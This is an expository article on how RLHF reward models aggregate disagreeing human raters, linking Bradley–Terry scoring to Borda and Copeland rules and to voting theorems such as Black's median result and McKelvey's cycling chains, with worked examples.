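# Projecting value disagreements onto a single axis in AI preference modeling

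## What it means to put disagreement on one axis

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgments. A person, called a rater or annotator, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to train the chatbot toward the kind of response people pick. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its middle step, preference modeling, developers fit a statistical model to the recorded choices to predict which response people will prefer.

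Raters disagree a good deal, and for many reasons at once, including politics, religion, taste in writing, and how much they already know about the subject. Describing all of this with a single dimension sometimes works well and sometimes hides most of the disagreement. Political left to right is the obvious candidate, and it is appealing because one number per person is easy to estimate and explain. "One dimension" can mean either a line on which people have positions or a score that ranks responses, and the two are easily confused.

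### An example with two causes

Suppose people choose between two responses to the prompt "Write a short speech to open a new food bank." One thanks the government for its funding and closes with a prayer. The other thanks private donors and has no prayer. A left-wing believer prefers the first on both counts, and a right-wing atheist prefers the second. A left-wing atheist and a right-wing believer each like one thing about each speech, so their choice depends on which issue matters more to them. The data shows only which response each person chose, so someone who sees a 55–45 split cannot tell whether politics, religion, or a mixture of the two produced it.

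Real politics and religion are less separate than this. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, and the conservative raters reported higher religiosity. A correlation like that helps a one-axis model, since a person's politics can then be used to partly predict their religion. But the two were not interchangeable, because political affiliation predicted the harm ratings and the importance of religion did not on its own.

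### From choices to a score

Preference data are records of choices like these: a prompt, two responses, and a note of which one the rater preferred. A reward model is a function, in practice a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers usually connect the numbers to the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write as

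P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A leads by 1, it is about 73%, and if A leads by 2, about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, with no other data, the best fit sets r(A) − r(B) to log(0.6/0.4), which is about 0.41. With many responses, and under ideal conditions, the fitted scores rank the responses by how often raters prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative (its Borda score).

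In the next stage, developers adjust the language model to raise the average score of its responses, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. In the idealized version that Halpern and colleagues analyze, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favors higher scores. Suppose A and B started out equally likely and raters split 60–40 in favor of A. With β = 1, the trained model chooses A over B 60% of the time. That rises to 88% with β = 5 and 98% with β = 10, so a modest majority among raters can nearly eliminate the response the minority preferred.

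### Positions and projections

None of this shows where the raters themselves stand, but the ideal point model does. Coombs proposed it in psychology, and *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) applies it to AI preference data. Each rater has a favourite spot, or ideal point, in a space of possible responses and tends to prefer the nearer of two responses. If x is the rater's ideal point and y and z are the positions of two responses, the probability of choosing y increases with |z − x|² − |y − x|², the amount by which z is further away in squared distance. When the two are about equally far from x, the rater is about equally likely to choose either.

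An axis is a direction in this space, given by a vector w of length 1. Projection replaces the vector x with the single number w·x, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. On any axis, some different vectors get the same number. For example, let the first coordinate be politics (negative for left, positive for right) and the second be religion (positive for devout). A left-wing believer is at (−2, 1) and a left-wing atheist at (−2, −1). On a purely political axis, w = (1, 0), both get −2, so their religious difference is lost. Changing the axis to w = (0.6, 0.8) separates them, giving −0.4 for the believer and −2 for the atheist, but a right-wing atheist at (2, −2) then gets the same number as the left-wing believer.

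The usual measure of how much variation an axis keeps is its share of the total variance. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) reviews the standard technique, which finds the unit vector along which the projected positions vary most and reports that share. Suppose raters' positions vary along three independent directions with variances 4, 3 and 1, for a total of 8. The variance along a unit vector w is 4w₁² + 3w₂² + w₃². Since the three squares add up to 1, this variance can never exceed 4, so the best single axis keeps half of the total. An axis halfway between the first two directions keeps 3.5 out of 8, and two axes along those directions together keep 7 out of 8.

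This share depends on the units of measurement. Doubling the width of the scale for the second direction raises its variance from 3 to 12. The best axis then runs along that direction and keeps 12 out of 17, or 71%, of the variance, although nobody's views have changed. That would pass the 70% cut-off that Jolliffe and Cadima describe as a common but subjective way to decide how many components to keep. Analysts often avoid the problem by rescaling all variables to equal variance. Here that would leave three equal directions, and the best axis would keep only a third of the variance.

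An axis's share of the variance is also different from the share of choices it predicts correctly. Expanding the squared distances above shows that x affects the choice between y and z only through x·(y − z), that is, through the rater's position along the line joining the two responses. So if two responses differ only in the direction with variance 1, the axis that keeps half of all variation doesn't help predict which one a rater will choose. Any single comparison needs only one axis, but comparisons that point in different directions need different axes, so no single axis can fully represent them all.

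### One axis for raters, one score for responses

A one-axis model gives each rater a position, so two raters may rank the same responses in opposite orders. A scalar reward model gives each response a single number and has no positions for raters. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things a reward model compresses into that number, but the trade-offs between them are the same for every rater.

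A small example shows how a line of political positions differs from a single scale of scores. Three equally large groups of raters are at −1, 0 and +1 on a political line, and responses L, M and R are at the same three points. The left group ranks them L, M, R and the right group ranks them R, M, L. The centre group puts M first and splits evenly between the other two. Overall, two thirds of raters prefer M to L, two thirds prefer M to R, and L ties with R. Bradley–Terry reproduces these shares exactly, with scores of 0 for L and R and log 2 (about 0.69) for M. But a single set of scores for all raters makes M everyone's favourite, when only a third of them rank it first. M may well be the sensible answer for a system that must tell everybody the same thing, but the scores describe the left and right groups' preferences poorly.

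A scalar reward can represent disagreement only as random variation in raters' choices. In the example, every rater has the same two-thirds chance of choosing M over L, so a rater's answer today wouldn't help predict their answer tomorrow. On the one-axis account, the left group would pick L again. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, compare the standard approach to assuming a single user who has the average preference of the population. If 51% prefer one response and 49% the other, always giving the majority's choice leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while choosing at random in those proportions leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. They instead learn a set of features that all raters share and give each rater personal weights on them. With only one feature, and weights that may be negative, this places raters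 on a single axis.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested how well a single axis captures disagreement. They simulated 60 raters with known tastes, who gave opposite verdicts on 37% of the distinct response pairs. A single direction fitted to the whole population, which gives each response one score, predicted 52% of held-out choices. Adding a positive or negative weight for each rater raised this to 89%. The negative weights mattered. An existing method with one direction but no negative weights stayed at 51% because it could not represent a rater who dislikes what another likes.

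Allowing for lasting differences between raters in a model does not guarantee that it will find any. In two real datasets, PRISM, with feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and Community Alignment, with 15,000 people in five countries, the rater-specific terms added nothing reliable to the shared direction. The method did detect an artificial preference that the researchers planted in the PRISM data, but it could still have missed weaker tastes or tastes that show up in the data in some other form.

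Comparing a model's predictions with the population total cannot show whether the model represents each group correctly. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give the example of two equal groups, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still correctly predicts 50% overall. Wu and Bodhwani also distinguish finding one broadly acceptable response from representing the range of preferences, which is roughly the difference between response M and the three groups who voted on it.

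### Mistakes, values and missing opinions

Whether it is reasonable to collapse a disagreement onto one axis depends on the kind of disagreement. Raters who judge whether a dose of medicine is safe are seeking the same answer, so their differences are mostly error, which pooling tends to cancel out. Knowing their politics adds little. When raters want different things from a speech, pooling favors some preferences over others. Halpern and colleagues argue that reward modeling then goes beyond statistical estimation and becomes a way of aggregating preferences, which fixes the trade-offs between values where few people can see them. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) makes a related distinction between random variation and systematic variation, which a model can learn.

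In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined which kind of disagreement is more common in ordinary preference data. In two datasets where several annotators had judged each pair of responses, they found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in the first and 24% in the second. Factors such as length, complexity or a vague prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. For instance, one prompt asked the system to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server and the other started acting like one, and both readings of the prompt seem fair. Errors played a part in 14% of the divided pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. The researchers inferred these causes from samples without asking the annotators, and they agreed with one another only moderately. Still, very little of the disagreement looks like a split between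 left and right. Reward models trained on the same data favoured one response about as firmly on divided pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed.

Some answers have no settled preference behind them, but a one-axis model will still assign the rater a position. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a PRISM rater who had scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Among 683 cases in which a PRISM rater had scored two near-identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20%. In the PluriHarms data the figure was 36%, though some of those prompts differed in ways that could justify a gap. This noise doesn't simply average out, because the less consistent PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the others.

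### What the raters are there to do

Even when a disagreement is genuine, designers have to decide what role raters should play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three. On the extension model, raters apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. On the evidence model, they provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. On the authority model, they have some right to decide because they are a random or representative sample of the public.

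The same split vote means something different in each role. For extension, dissent is noise around the designers' view. OpenAI's InstructGPT project worked largely this way and screened prospective annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. A single verdict per item is usually enough for extension and can be enough for factual questions too. When the raters are evidence of community opinion, the designers want to know the percentage on each side, which a majority verdict discards. On the authority model, the choice of rule for combining votes is a question of fairness. Coyne takes majority rule as a starting point but thinks it needs further argument.

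Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separable dimensions and giving each one its own raters, instructions and method of combining answers. Designers could largely decide the tone. Judgments of offensiveness should rest on evidence of community standards, and a representative body should decide whether a chatbot takes a stance on a political controversy. For the food bank speech, this would mean asking separate questions about the political credit and the prayer, so that each disagreement is recorded on its own.

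That takes more resources, and Coyne acknowledges that it leaves open the hard question of how much each dimension should count. Somebody has to decide, because the system still has to produce one speech. With a single reward, that decision is implicit. Voting on whole speeches may not settle the question either, because with several dimensions, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

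## Voting theorems: one dimension and several

Political scientists call such a loop a majority cycle, or a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied elections in eighteenth-century France. When all the responses on offer form a cycle, developers cannot give people what most of them prefer, because whichever response they pick, most raters would prefer another. Developers would like to find a majority winner (also called a Condorcet winner), which is a response that beats every other in a pairwise vote. Work by economists and political scientists between 1948 and 1991 showed that there is much more reason to expect one when everything lies on a line than when it lies in a plane.

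### Black's theorem

Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, published the central result in 1948. It concerns a committee whose members have single-peaked preferences, meaning the options can be lined up so that each person has one favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. It doesn't matter how quickly a person's liking falls off or how they compare options on opposite sides of their favourite. Vlek (2009) recounts in *Duncan Black* that Black expected such preferences for numerical questions like the legal school-leaving age. The length of a chatbot's response is another plausible case, since someone who wants 200 words will probably prefer 400 words to 800. But a rater who wants either a one-line answer or a full essay, and dislikes anything in between, has two peaks and so doesn't meet the condition.

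Black's theorem says that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. Suppose five raters choose among responses of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words, and their favourites are 50, 100, 200, 200 and 800. The median favourite, 200, beats the 100-word response 3–2 and the 400- and 800-word responses 4–1. It also beats the 50-word response, either 3–2 or 4–1 depending on how the rater who likes 100 words best votes.

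Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, proves the theorem in a few lines. If m is the median favourite and x is any option to its left, at least half of the raters have their favourite at m or to its right. With an odd number of raters, these raters form a majority. For each of them, m either is their favourite or lies between it and x, so they prefer m to x. The same argument, reversed, covers options to the right.

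It follows that majorities cannot form a cycle, provided no rater is indifferent between two options. If they did, we could discard every option outside the cycle. Preferences over the remaining options would still be single-peaked on the same line, so one option would have to beat all the others. But every option in a cycle loses to the one before it. The majority therefore ranks all the options in a consistent order.

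The result depends only on the order of the favourites. If the rater who wanted 800 words wanted 8,000 instead, the average favourite would rise from 270 words to 1,710, but the median would stay at 200. For the same reason, exaggerating doesn't help a voter. Vlek lists as a consequence of Black's proof that no voter or group of voters can get a result they like better by voting against their real preferences. With an even number of voters, two medians can tie, and Black left the choice between them to the chair.

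The majority winner can differ from the response with the highest Borda score, even in one dimension. Suppose three of five raters rank a 50-word response first, a 200-word response second and an 800-word response last, while the other two rank them 200, 800, 50. The 50-word response beats each of the others 3–2. But raters prefer the 200-word response to a randomly drawn alternative 70% of the time, compared with 60% for the 50-word response, so a reward model that ranks by Borda score would rank the 200-word response first.

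### Lining up the raters

Black's condition orders the responses along a line. A companion theorem orders the raters instead, which is closer to what people usually mean by a left–right axis. Preferences are single-crossing if the raters can be lined up so that, for every pair of responses, those who prefer one all stand to one side of those who prefer the other. If the middle rater prefers x to y, so does everyone on at least one side, and together they make a majority. The majority's ranking is therefore the same as the middle rater's, so it contains no cycles.

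When raters and responses have positions on the same line and each rater prefers the nearer response, both conditions hold. A rater prefers y to z exactly when the rater is on y's side of the midpoint between y and z, so each pair of responses divides the raters at a single point.

But the two conditions are not the same in general. In an example from Osborne, three people rank four options, which we can take to be responses a, b, c and d in order of length. Their rankings are abcd, bcda and cbad. Each has a single peak on the line of lengths, but no ordering of the three people is single-crossing. Only the second prefers d to a, only the third prefers c to b, and only the first prefers a to b, so each would have to come first or last in the ordering, which three people can't all do. Black's theorem still guarantees that b wins, but the majority ranking is b, c, a, d, which none of the three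 people holds, so no "typical rater" could stand in for the group on every comparison.

Giving each rater a single number is also not enough to rule out cycles. In *Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces*, De Donder, Le Breton and Peluso study voters who differ in only one characteristic but vote on policies with two dimensions, and find that a majority winner generally doesn't exist. This can happen, for example, when raters' favourite responses lie along a curve, such as an arc of a circle. One number fixes each rater's place on the arc, but the favourites don't lie on a straight line, and the responses can still differ along two dimensions.

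### Three raters and three responses

A small example in the plane shows how a cycle arises and how projection affects it. The two coordinates might be a response's length and how technical it is. The raters' ideal points form an equilateral triangle, with rater 1 at (0, 0), rater 2 at (1, 0) and rater 3 at (0.5, 0.87). The candidate responses are A at (0.15, 0.26), B at (0.70, 0) and C at (0.65, 0.61). Each rater prefers the nearer response.

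| | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.89 | A, B, C |
| Rater 2 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.70 | B, C, A |
| Rater 3 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.30 | C, A, B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each vote is 2–1, and the three results form a cycle even though each rater's own ranking is consistent. No scalar reward can reproduce all three results, because A's score would have to be above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's.

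Suppose an analyst projects everything onto a single axis, the line through two of the three raters. Those two land at 0 and 1, and the third lands at 0.5. By Black's theorem, the response nearest to the middle rater wins.

| Axis through | Middle rater | A | B | C | Majority winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.65 | C |
| Raters 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.70 | A |
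| Raters 3 and 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.15 | B |

The cycle disappears in every case, and the analyst's choice of axis determines which response wins. The usual statistical method, choosing the axis that keeps the most variance, doesn't help here because the three raters' positions vary equally in all directions, so every axis keeps exactly half of the variance.

The projection also looks more accurate than it is. On the axis through raters 1 and 2, seven of the nine individual comparisons are correct (78%), but rater 1 wrongly appears to prefer C to B, and rater 3 wrongly appears to prefer B to A. Because the votes on those two pairs were close, these errors reverse two of the three majority results. In the projection, the group ranks C first, then B, then A, but majorities actually prefer A to B and B to C.

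An analyst who looked only at the projected positions would not see a cycle in the raters' actual majority preferences, because points on a line with nearest-response preferences never produce one. A cycle-free ranking from a one-axis model is therefore not evidence that one axis was appropriate.

### When a majority winner exists in the plane

In the plane, the counterpart of the median is a point that is a median in every direction. A median line has no more than half of the raters' ideal points on either side. With an odd number of raters, a point is unbeaten if and only if every median line passes through it. Otto Davis, Morris DeGroot and Melvin Hinich published the condition for an unbeaten point in 1972, and *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) restates it in this form. The condition assumes that raters prefer the nearer response in straight-line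 distance, and that any point in the plane could be a response.

To see why, take a response x and a challenger y. The line halfway between them, at right angles to the line joining them, separates the raters who prefer x from those who prefer y. If x lies on every median line, the one parallel to this halfway line runs through x. At least half of the raters are on that median line or on the side away from y, and all of them are nearer to x than to y, so y cannot win. Now suppose some line through x has more than half of the raters strictly on one side. Let y be a point on that side, reached by moving from x at right angles to the line. If y is close enough to x, all of those raters are nearer to y than to x, and x loses.

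The three raters fail this test. Each side of their triangle is a median line, with two raters on it and one off it, and the three sides share no common point. Three raters can pass only if they lie on a straight line, which is Black's one-dimensional case.

With more raters, the condition holds only if their positions are delicately balanced. Osborne explains that a line turning around the winning point must always meet raters in pairs, so that the two sides stay even. Seven raters can satisfy this if one is at the centre and the others form pairs on opposite sides, but a small shift by one of them can break the balance. Four raters in a plane always have an unbeaten point, though it may only tie with some challengers. For three raters, or for five or more, most arrangements have no unbeaten point.

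A large population could come closer to meeting the condition than a handful of raters. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends it to a continuous distribution of voters. At a majority winner, the share of voters who want to move in any range of directions must equal the share who want to move in the opposite directions. The centre of a symmetric bell-shaped distribution meets this condition and therefore wins, but a lopsided distribution generally has no such point.

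Davis, DeGroot and Hinich showed that if the plane contains an unbeaten point, any response closer to that point beats any response farther away in a majority vote. The majority then ranks responses as a single rater at that point would. One score per response, its closeness to the point, therefore reproduces every majority vote, even though the raters themselves differ in two dimensions.

When there are few candidate responses, the failure of the condition is also less serious, because one of them can still be a majority winner. If a compromise D is added at (0.50, 0.29), the centre of the triangle, it is about 0.58 from every rater and beats each of A, B and C by 2–1. D is then the majority winner among the four, although A, B and C still form a cycle. This resembles a generalization that Osborne describes, in which the options form a branching tree and preferences are single-peaked along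 every path through it. Here D is the hub, and A, B and C are the ends of three branches.

But adding another response can stop D from winning. Suppose we add E at (0.50, 0), halfway between raters 1 and 2. Both are 0.50 from it, so they prefer it to D and outvote rater 3. E loses to A, and A loses to D, so the enlarged set has a cycle with no winner. Whether a set of responses has a majority winner therefore depends on both the responses and the raters.

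Whether a majority winner exists also depends on how raters combine the two dimensions. Suppose they add the horizontal and vertical gaps instead of measuring in a straight line. Osborne proves that these "city block" preferences always give a majority winner in the plane, the point whose coordinates are the medians on each dimension. For the three raters, that point is E. A, B and C still form a cycle, but E now beats all three. This guarantee does not hold in three or more dimensions.

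### Where a series of votes can lead

If every response can be defeated, a series of votes can in principle lead outside the small region of reasonable compromises. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed this for voters who prefer the nearer option in a space of two or more dimensions. If no point is unbeaten, then from any point to any other there is a chain of options, each of which beats the one before. Whoever decides what to put to a vote, and in what order, can therefore reach any outcome from any starting point.

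With the three raters, three votes are enough to get from the compromise D to a response that all of them like less.

| Vote | Current response | Challenger | Raters who prefer the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D (0.50, 0.29) | E (0.50, 0) | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | E (0.50, 0) | F (−0.20, 0.40) | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | F (−0.20, 0.40) | G (1.20, 1.20) | 2 and 3 |

A different pair of raters forms the majority that approves each step. Yet G is 1.70 from rater 1, 1.22 from rater 2 and 0.77 from rater 3, while D is only 0.58 from each of them. D would beat G 3–0 in a direct vote, but the person running the agenda does not have to hold one.

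The result also holds for preferences that aren't based on straight-line distance. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, assumes only that each person's preferences vary continuously and that no two people have the same preferences in the neighbourhood of any point. Under those conditions, one can generally expect virtually all points to belong to the same cycle, including options that everybody considers worse than some alternative. Exceptions require extremely restrictive conditions. Norman Schofield had proved a related version for smooth preferences in 1978, and gave conditions under which the chain can become a continuous path of small changes. Jeffrey Banks later found and corrected errors in some of Schofield's proofs.

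A developer who keeps a current response, tests it against one new candidate at a time and retains whichever most raters prefer is running an agenda of this kind. Ordinary reward modeling pools many comparisons and fits all the scores together, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Both methods share a weakness, which is that somebody selects the comparisons. The theorem shows that a chain exists, not what usually happens. According to Feld and colleagues, to exploit the chain an agenda setter needs to know everyone's preferences and be free to propose as many options as necessary, as far apart as necessary. The voters must also act on the slightest difference and always vote sincerely. How often real votes form cycles is an empirical question.

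### The yolk

The chain may also have to be very long. Feld and colleagues measure the required length using the yolk, which John Ferejohn, Richard McKelvey and Edward Packel introduced in 1984. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If an unbeaten point exists, all median lines meet there and the yolk shrinks to that point. Otherwise, its centre gives a rough middle of the group, and its radius r shows how far the group is from having an unbeaten point.

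A response beats any other that lies more than 2r further from the centre of the yolk. If y is more than 2r further out than x, the line halfway between them passes more than r from the centre, so the entire yolk is on x's side. The median line parallel to that halfway line must touch the yolk, so it is on x's side too. At least half of the raters are on this median line or on the side of it away from y, so they all prefer x.

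The same geometry explains why McKelvey's chain exists. If r is greater than zero, the agenda setter can always find a median line that just touches the yolk and has both the centre and the current response on the same side. Reflecting the response across that line gives a point further from the centre, and a challenger just short of that point beats the current response. With the right choice of line, each vote increases the squared distance from the centre by nearly 4r² or more, so the setter can move the response as far out as needed. Once the current response is more than 2r further from the centre than the intended one, the intended one wins the next vote.

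Moving outward is slow when the yolk is small, because each vote can move the outcome outward by at most 2r, where r is the yolk's radius. Approaching that limit requires jumping back and forth across the middle of the group. Moving inward to any response nearer the centre than the current one takes at most two votes. *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice* (Grofman and Feld, 1992) shows that for three raters, the yolk is the circle inscribed in their triangle. In the example its radius is 0.29, which is very large, at half the distance from the centre to each rater. G lies just under 4r from the centre, so the general limit would allow two votes to reach it, but Feld and colleagues note that for raters at the corners of an equilateral triangle it takes at least three, as in the table.

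Grofman and Feld also draw the yolk for nine voters spaced evenly around a circle. If the circle has radius 1, the yolk's radius is sin(10°), or about 0.17. With 101 voters it would be about 0.016, and an agenda leading from the centre to the circle's edge would need at least 33 votes. Procedural rules restrict the setter further. If the current response must be in the last vote, as parliamentary practice normally requires of the status quo, the result can be at most 2r farther from the centre than the current response. If the setter must announce the whole agenda beforehand and voters plan ahead, the limit is 4r.

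A limit on how far each proposal may be from the current response has an even stronger effect far from the centre. Feld and colleagues calculate the case where r is 1 and the limit is 6. At a distance of 2 from the centre, the setter can still gain the full 2r in one vote. At a distance of 10, the possible gain falls to 29% of 2r, and at 30 it falls to 10%.

Even without a majority winner, pairwise votes tend to pull toward the middle, and an agenda setter with limited time will struggle to move the outcome far from it. But the calculations assume straight-line distances and an odd number of raters, and their practical importance depends on the yolk being small. Feld and colleagues expect it to usually be small and probably shrink as more voters join. That seems reasonable if views are widely scattered, but it fails if the new voters keep joining the same three camps. With a thousand raters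 split almost evenly among tight groups around the corners of the triangle, the yolk would be about as large as with three raters.

### Requiring more than a bare majority

Another way to stop the cycling is to make the current response harder to replace. In the table above, every change passed with two votes out of three. If a change needed all three, D would have survived the first challenge. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that in two dimensions, a rule requiring more than two thirds of the votes always leaves at least one response that no other can replace, wherever the raters stand. Grofman and Feld give the general version, in which the required share must exceed w/(w + 1) for w dimensions. This threshold is 75% for three dimensions and 90% for nine, so the rule approaches unanimity when disagreements have many causes.

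Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found that a much lower threshold is enough if voters' views are suitably distributed. Under their conditions, no alternative can beat the favourite of the mean voter, whose position is the average of all voters' positions, under a 64% majority rule. This threshold does not rise with the number of dimensions.

There are two kinds of condition, one on how people judge options and one on how their views are distributed. The difference a person sees between two options must depend linearly on that person's characteristics. This holds when raters prefer the nearer response, because the comparison then depends only on the rater's position along the line joining the two responses. For the distribution of views, it is enough, for instance, to be log-concave, which roughly means having one hump and tails that thin out at least exponentially.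 Bell curves and even spreads over a disc or a rectangle are log-concave.

For nearest-response preferences, the argument resembles the one for median lines. If the current response is at the raters' average position and someone proposes a challenger, everyone who prefers the challenger is beyond the halfway line between the two responses. They are therefore also on the challenger's side of a parallel line through the average. For a log-concave distribution, no line through the average can have more than 1 − 1/e of the population on one side, which is about 63.2%, just short of 64%. The proof uses a theorem by András Prékopa and Christer Borell, which shows that adding up a log-concave distribution along all dimensions but one leaves a log-concave distribution on the remaining dimension. An exponential distribution, with most people bunched at one end and a long thin tail toward the other,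 reaches the 1 − 1/e limit exactly.

D is at the three raters' average position, but E beats it with 67% of the vote because of how the raters are spread. The average can also lose when raters form two distant camps. If 65% share one ideal point and 35% share another, the average lies between them, and the larger camp can vote to replace it with its own favourite. These raters are on a line and Black's theorem applies, so the number of dimensions doesn't cause the failure.

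Even where the 64% rule works, it protects a response against replacement and does not produce a ranking. Other responses near the average may be equally secure, so the outcome may depend on where the process started. A change that 60% of raters prefer is also rejected. That may be an advantage for a constitution, but it is harder to defend for a chatbot's default answer if that answer is the default only because somebody wrote it first.

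### One dimension at a time

Legislatures mostly avoid cycles without requiring a 64% majority, and Shepsle argued in 1979 that their internal organization prevents them. Committees have separate jurisdictions, and rules limit which amendments members may propose. Shepsle called the resulting stable outcome a structure-induced equilibrium. In the simplest version, members vote on one dimension at a time, so Black's theorem applies to each vote and the outcome combines the median position on each dimension. Shepsle and Weingast (1981), in *Structure-induced equilibrium and legislative choice*, likewise attribute legislative stability to restrictions on what members can trade and propose, and regard bargaining and vote trading as a distraction.

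Coyne's proposal to split annotation into separate dimensions has a similar structure. For the three raters in the plane, the median horizontal position is 0.50 and the median vertical position is 0, so voting by dimension selects E.

A would beat E by 2–1, but the procedure forbids proposing A because it changes both coordinates at once. The result, E, is therefore stable only while that restriction holds, and it is not a majority winner. In practice, raters also see whole responses, and the model may not have written one that matches the winning combination of positions.

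The method assumes that each rater's view on one dimension doesn't depend on the outcome of the other. Preferences based on straight-line distance along perpendicular axes meet this assumption, but real preferences may not. A rater might welcome a prayer in a speech that thanks private donors but find it out of place in one that thanks the government. Then it matters whether raters vote on the dimensions in sequence, with the earlier result fixed, or on each separately at the same time. De Donder and colleagues treat these as two distinct procedures.

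The designers of the vote must also choose the axes, and their choice affects the result. If they had drawn one axis along the line through raters 2 and 3 and the other at right angles to it, the medians would fall at the midpoint between those two raters, (0.75, 0.43). If they had drawn the first axis through raters 3 and 1, the result would be the midpoint between those two. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, but a different rater ends up furthest from the result.

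William Riker raised the general form of this difficulty in 1980. If rules determine outcomes, people who disagree about outcomes will also disagree about rules, and the choice of rules may be as unstable as the choice of outcomes. The projections of A, B and C are an example, since each axis makes a different response win. If the three raters knew this and voted on which axis to use, they would in effect be voting on the same three responses, and their votes would form the same cycle.

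## Reward model theorems: what one score does with disagreement

A reward model fits all its scores together, without a series of votes, but the scores still follow a voting rule. Scores from the Bradley–Terry model follow Borda's rule, which can disagree with the majority even on a single line, as the last section showed.

### Why Bradley–Terry follows the Borda score

The proof makes two assumptions that real training only approximates. Developers know exactly what share of raters prefers each response to each other one, and the model can give every response any score, independently of the rest. Take one prompt, and let P(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z. Developers draw pairs of responses at random, and training minimizes the average of −P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)). At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For response y, Halpern and colleagues show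 that this gives

average over z of P(y, z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is y's Borda score. The right side is an increasing function of r(y), and this function is the same for every response because z always runs over the same set. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward.

The equation also means that the fitted Bradley–Terry model matches each response's overall win rate, though it can mispredict every individual comparison. Ernst Zermelo used the same equation in 1929 to score tournaments, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the theorem for RLHF in 2024.

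Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects collect several judgments of each pair of responses and keep only the majority's verdict. The share of judgments favoring a response in each pair then becomes 0 or 1, and its average win rate becomes the fraction of majority votes it wins. Ranking responses by this fraction is the Copeland rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. If the majorities contain no cycle, the scores have no finite best fit, since moving them further apart always improves the fit. A small penalty on large scores fixes this without changing the order.

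*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) compares reward-based methods in general to computing Copeland winners. The theorem shows that this comparison is right for majority labels, but that these methods follow the Borda rule when each rater's choice is recorded separately.

### The median response can lose

Suppose three raters are at 0 on a line and two are at 0.6. The candidate responses are at 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and each rater prefers the nearer of any two. The Borda total below is the number of comparisons a response wins when every rater judges every pair.

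| Response | Rank for the three raters at 0 | Rank for the two raters at 0.6 | Majority votes won | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The median rater is at 0, so by Black's theorem the response at 0 wins every majority vote, each time by 3–2. Yet the response at 0.5 has the highest Borda total. Fitting Bradley–Terry to these votes gives it a score about 0.78 higher than the response at 0, which predicts that 69% of raters prefer it, when only 40% do. After further training with β = 5, a language model that used to give the two responses equally often would give the response at 0.5 about 50 times as often as the response at 0.

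If we drop the responses at 0.8 and 1.0, the response at 0 wins with a lead of 0.41. The dropped responses are nobody's favourite, but they affect the result because all five raters prefer 0.5 to them, while only three prefer 0 to them. Comparisons with them therefore raise the win rate of 0.5 more than that of 0.

Majority labels would return the median response to first place in this case. With an odd number of raters and single-peaked preferences, Copeland's ranking always matches the majority's. The drawback is that a 3–2 vote then counts as much as a 5–0 vote.

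*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of rankings as the earlier example of 50-, 200- and 800-word responses, but with colours as the options. It treats the Borda winner as a counterintuitive result and a reason to look for another rule.

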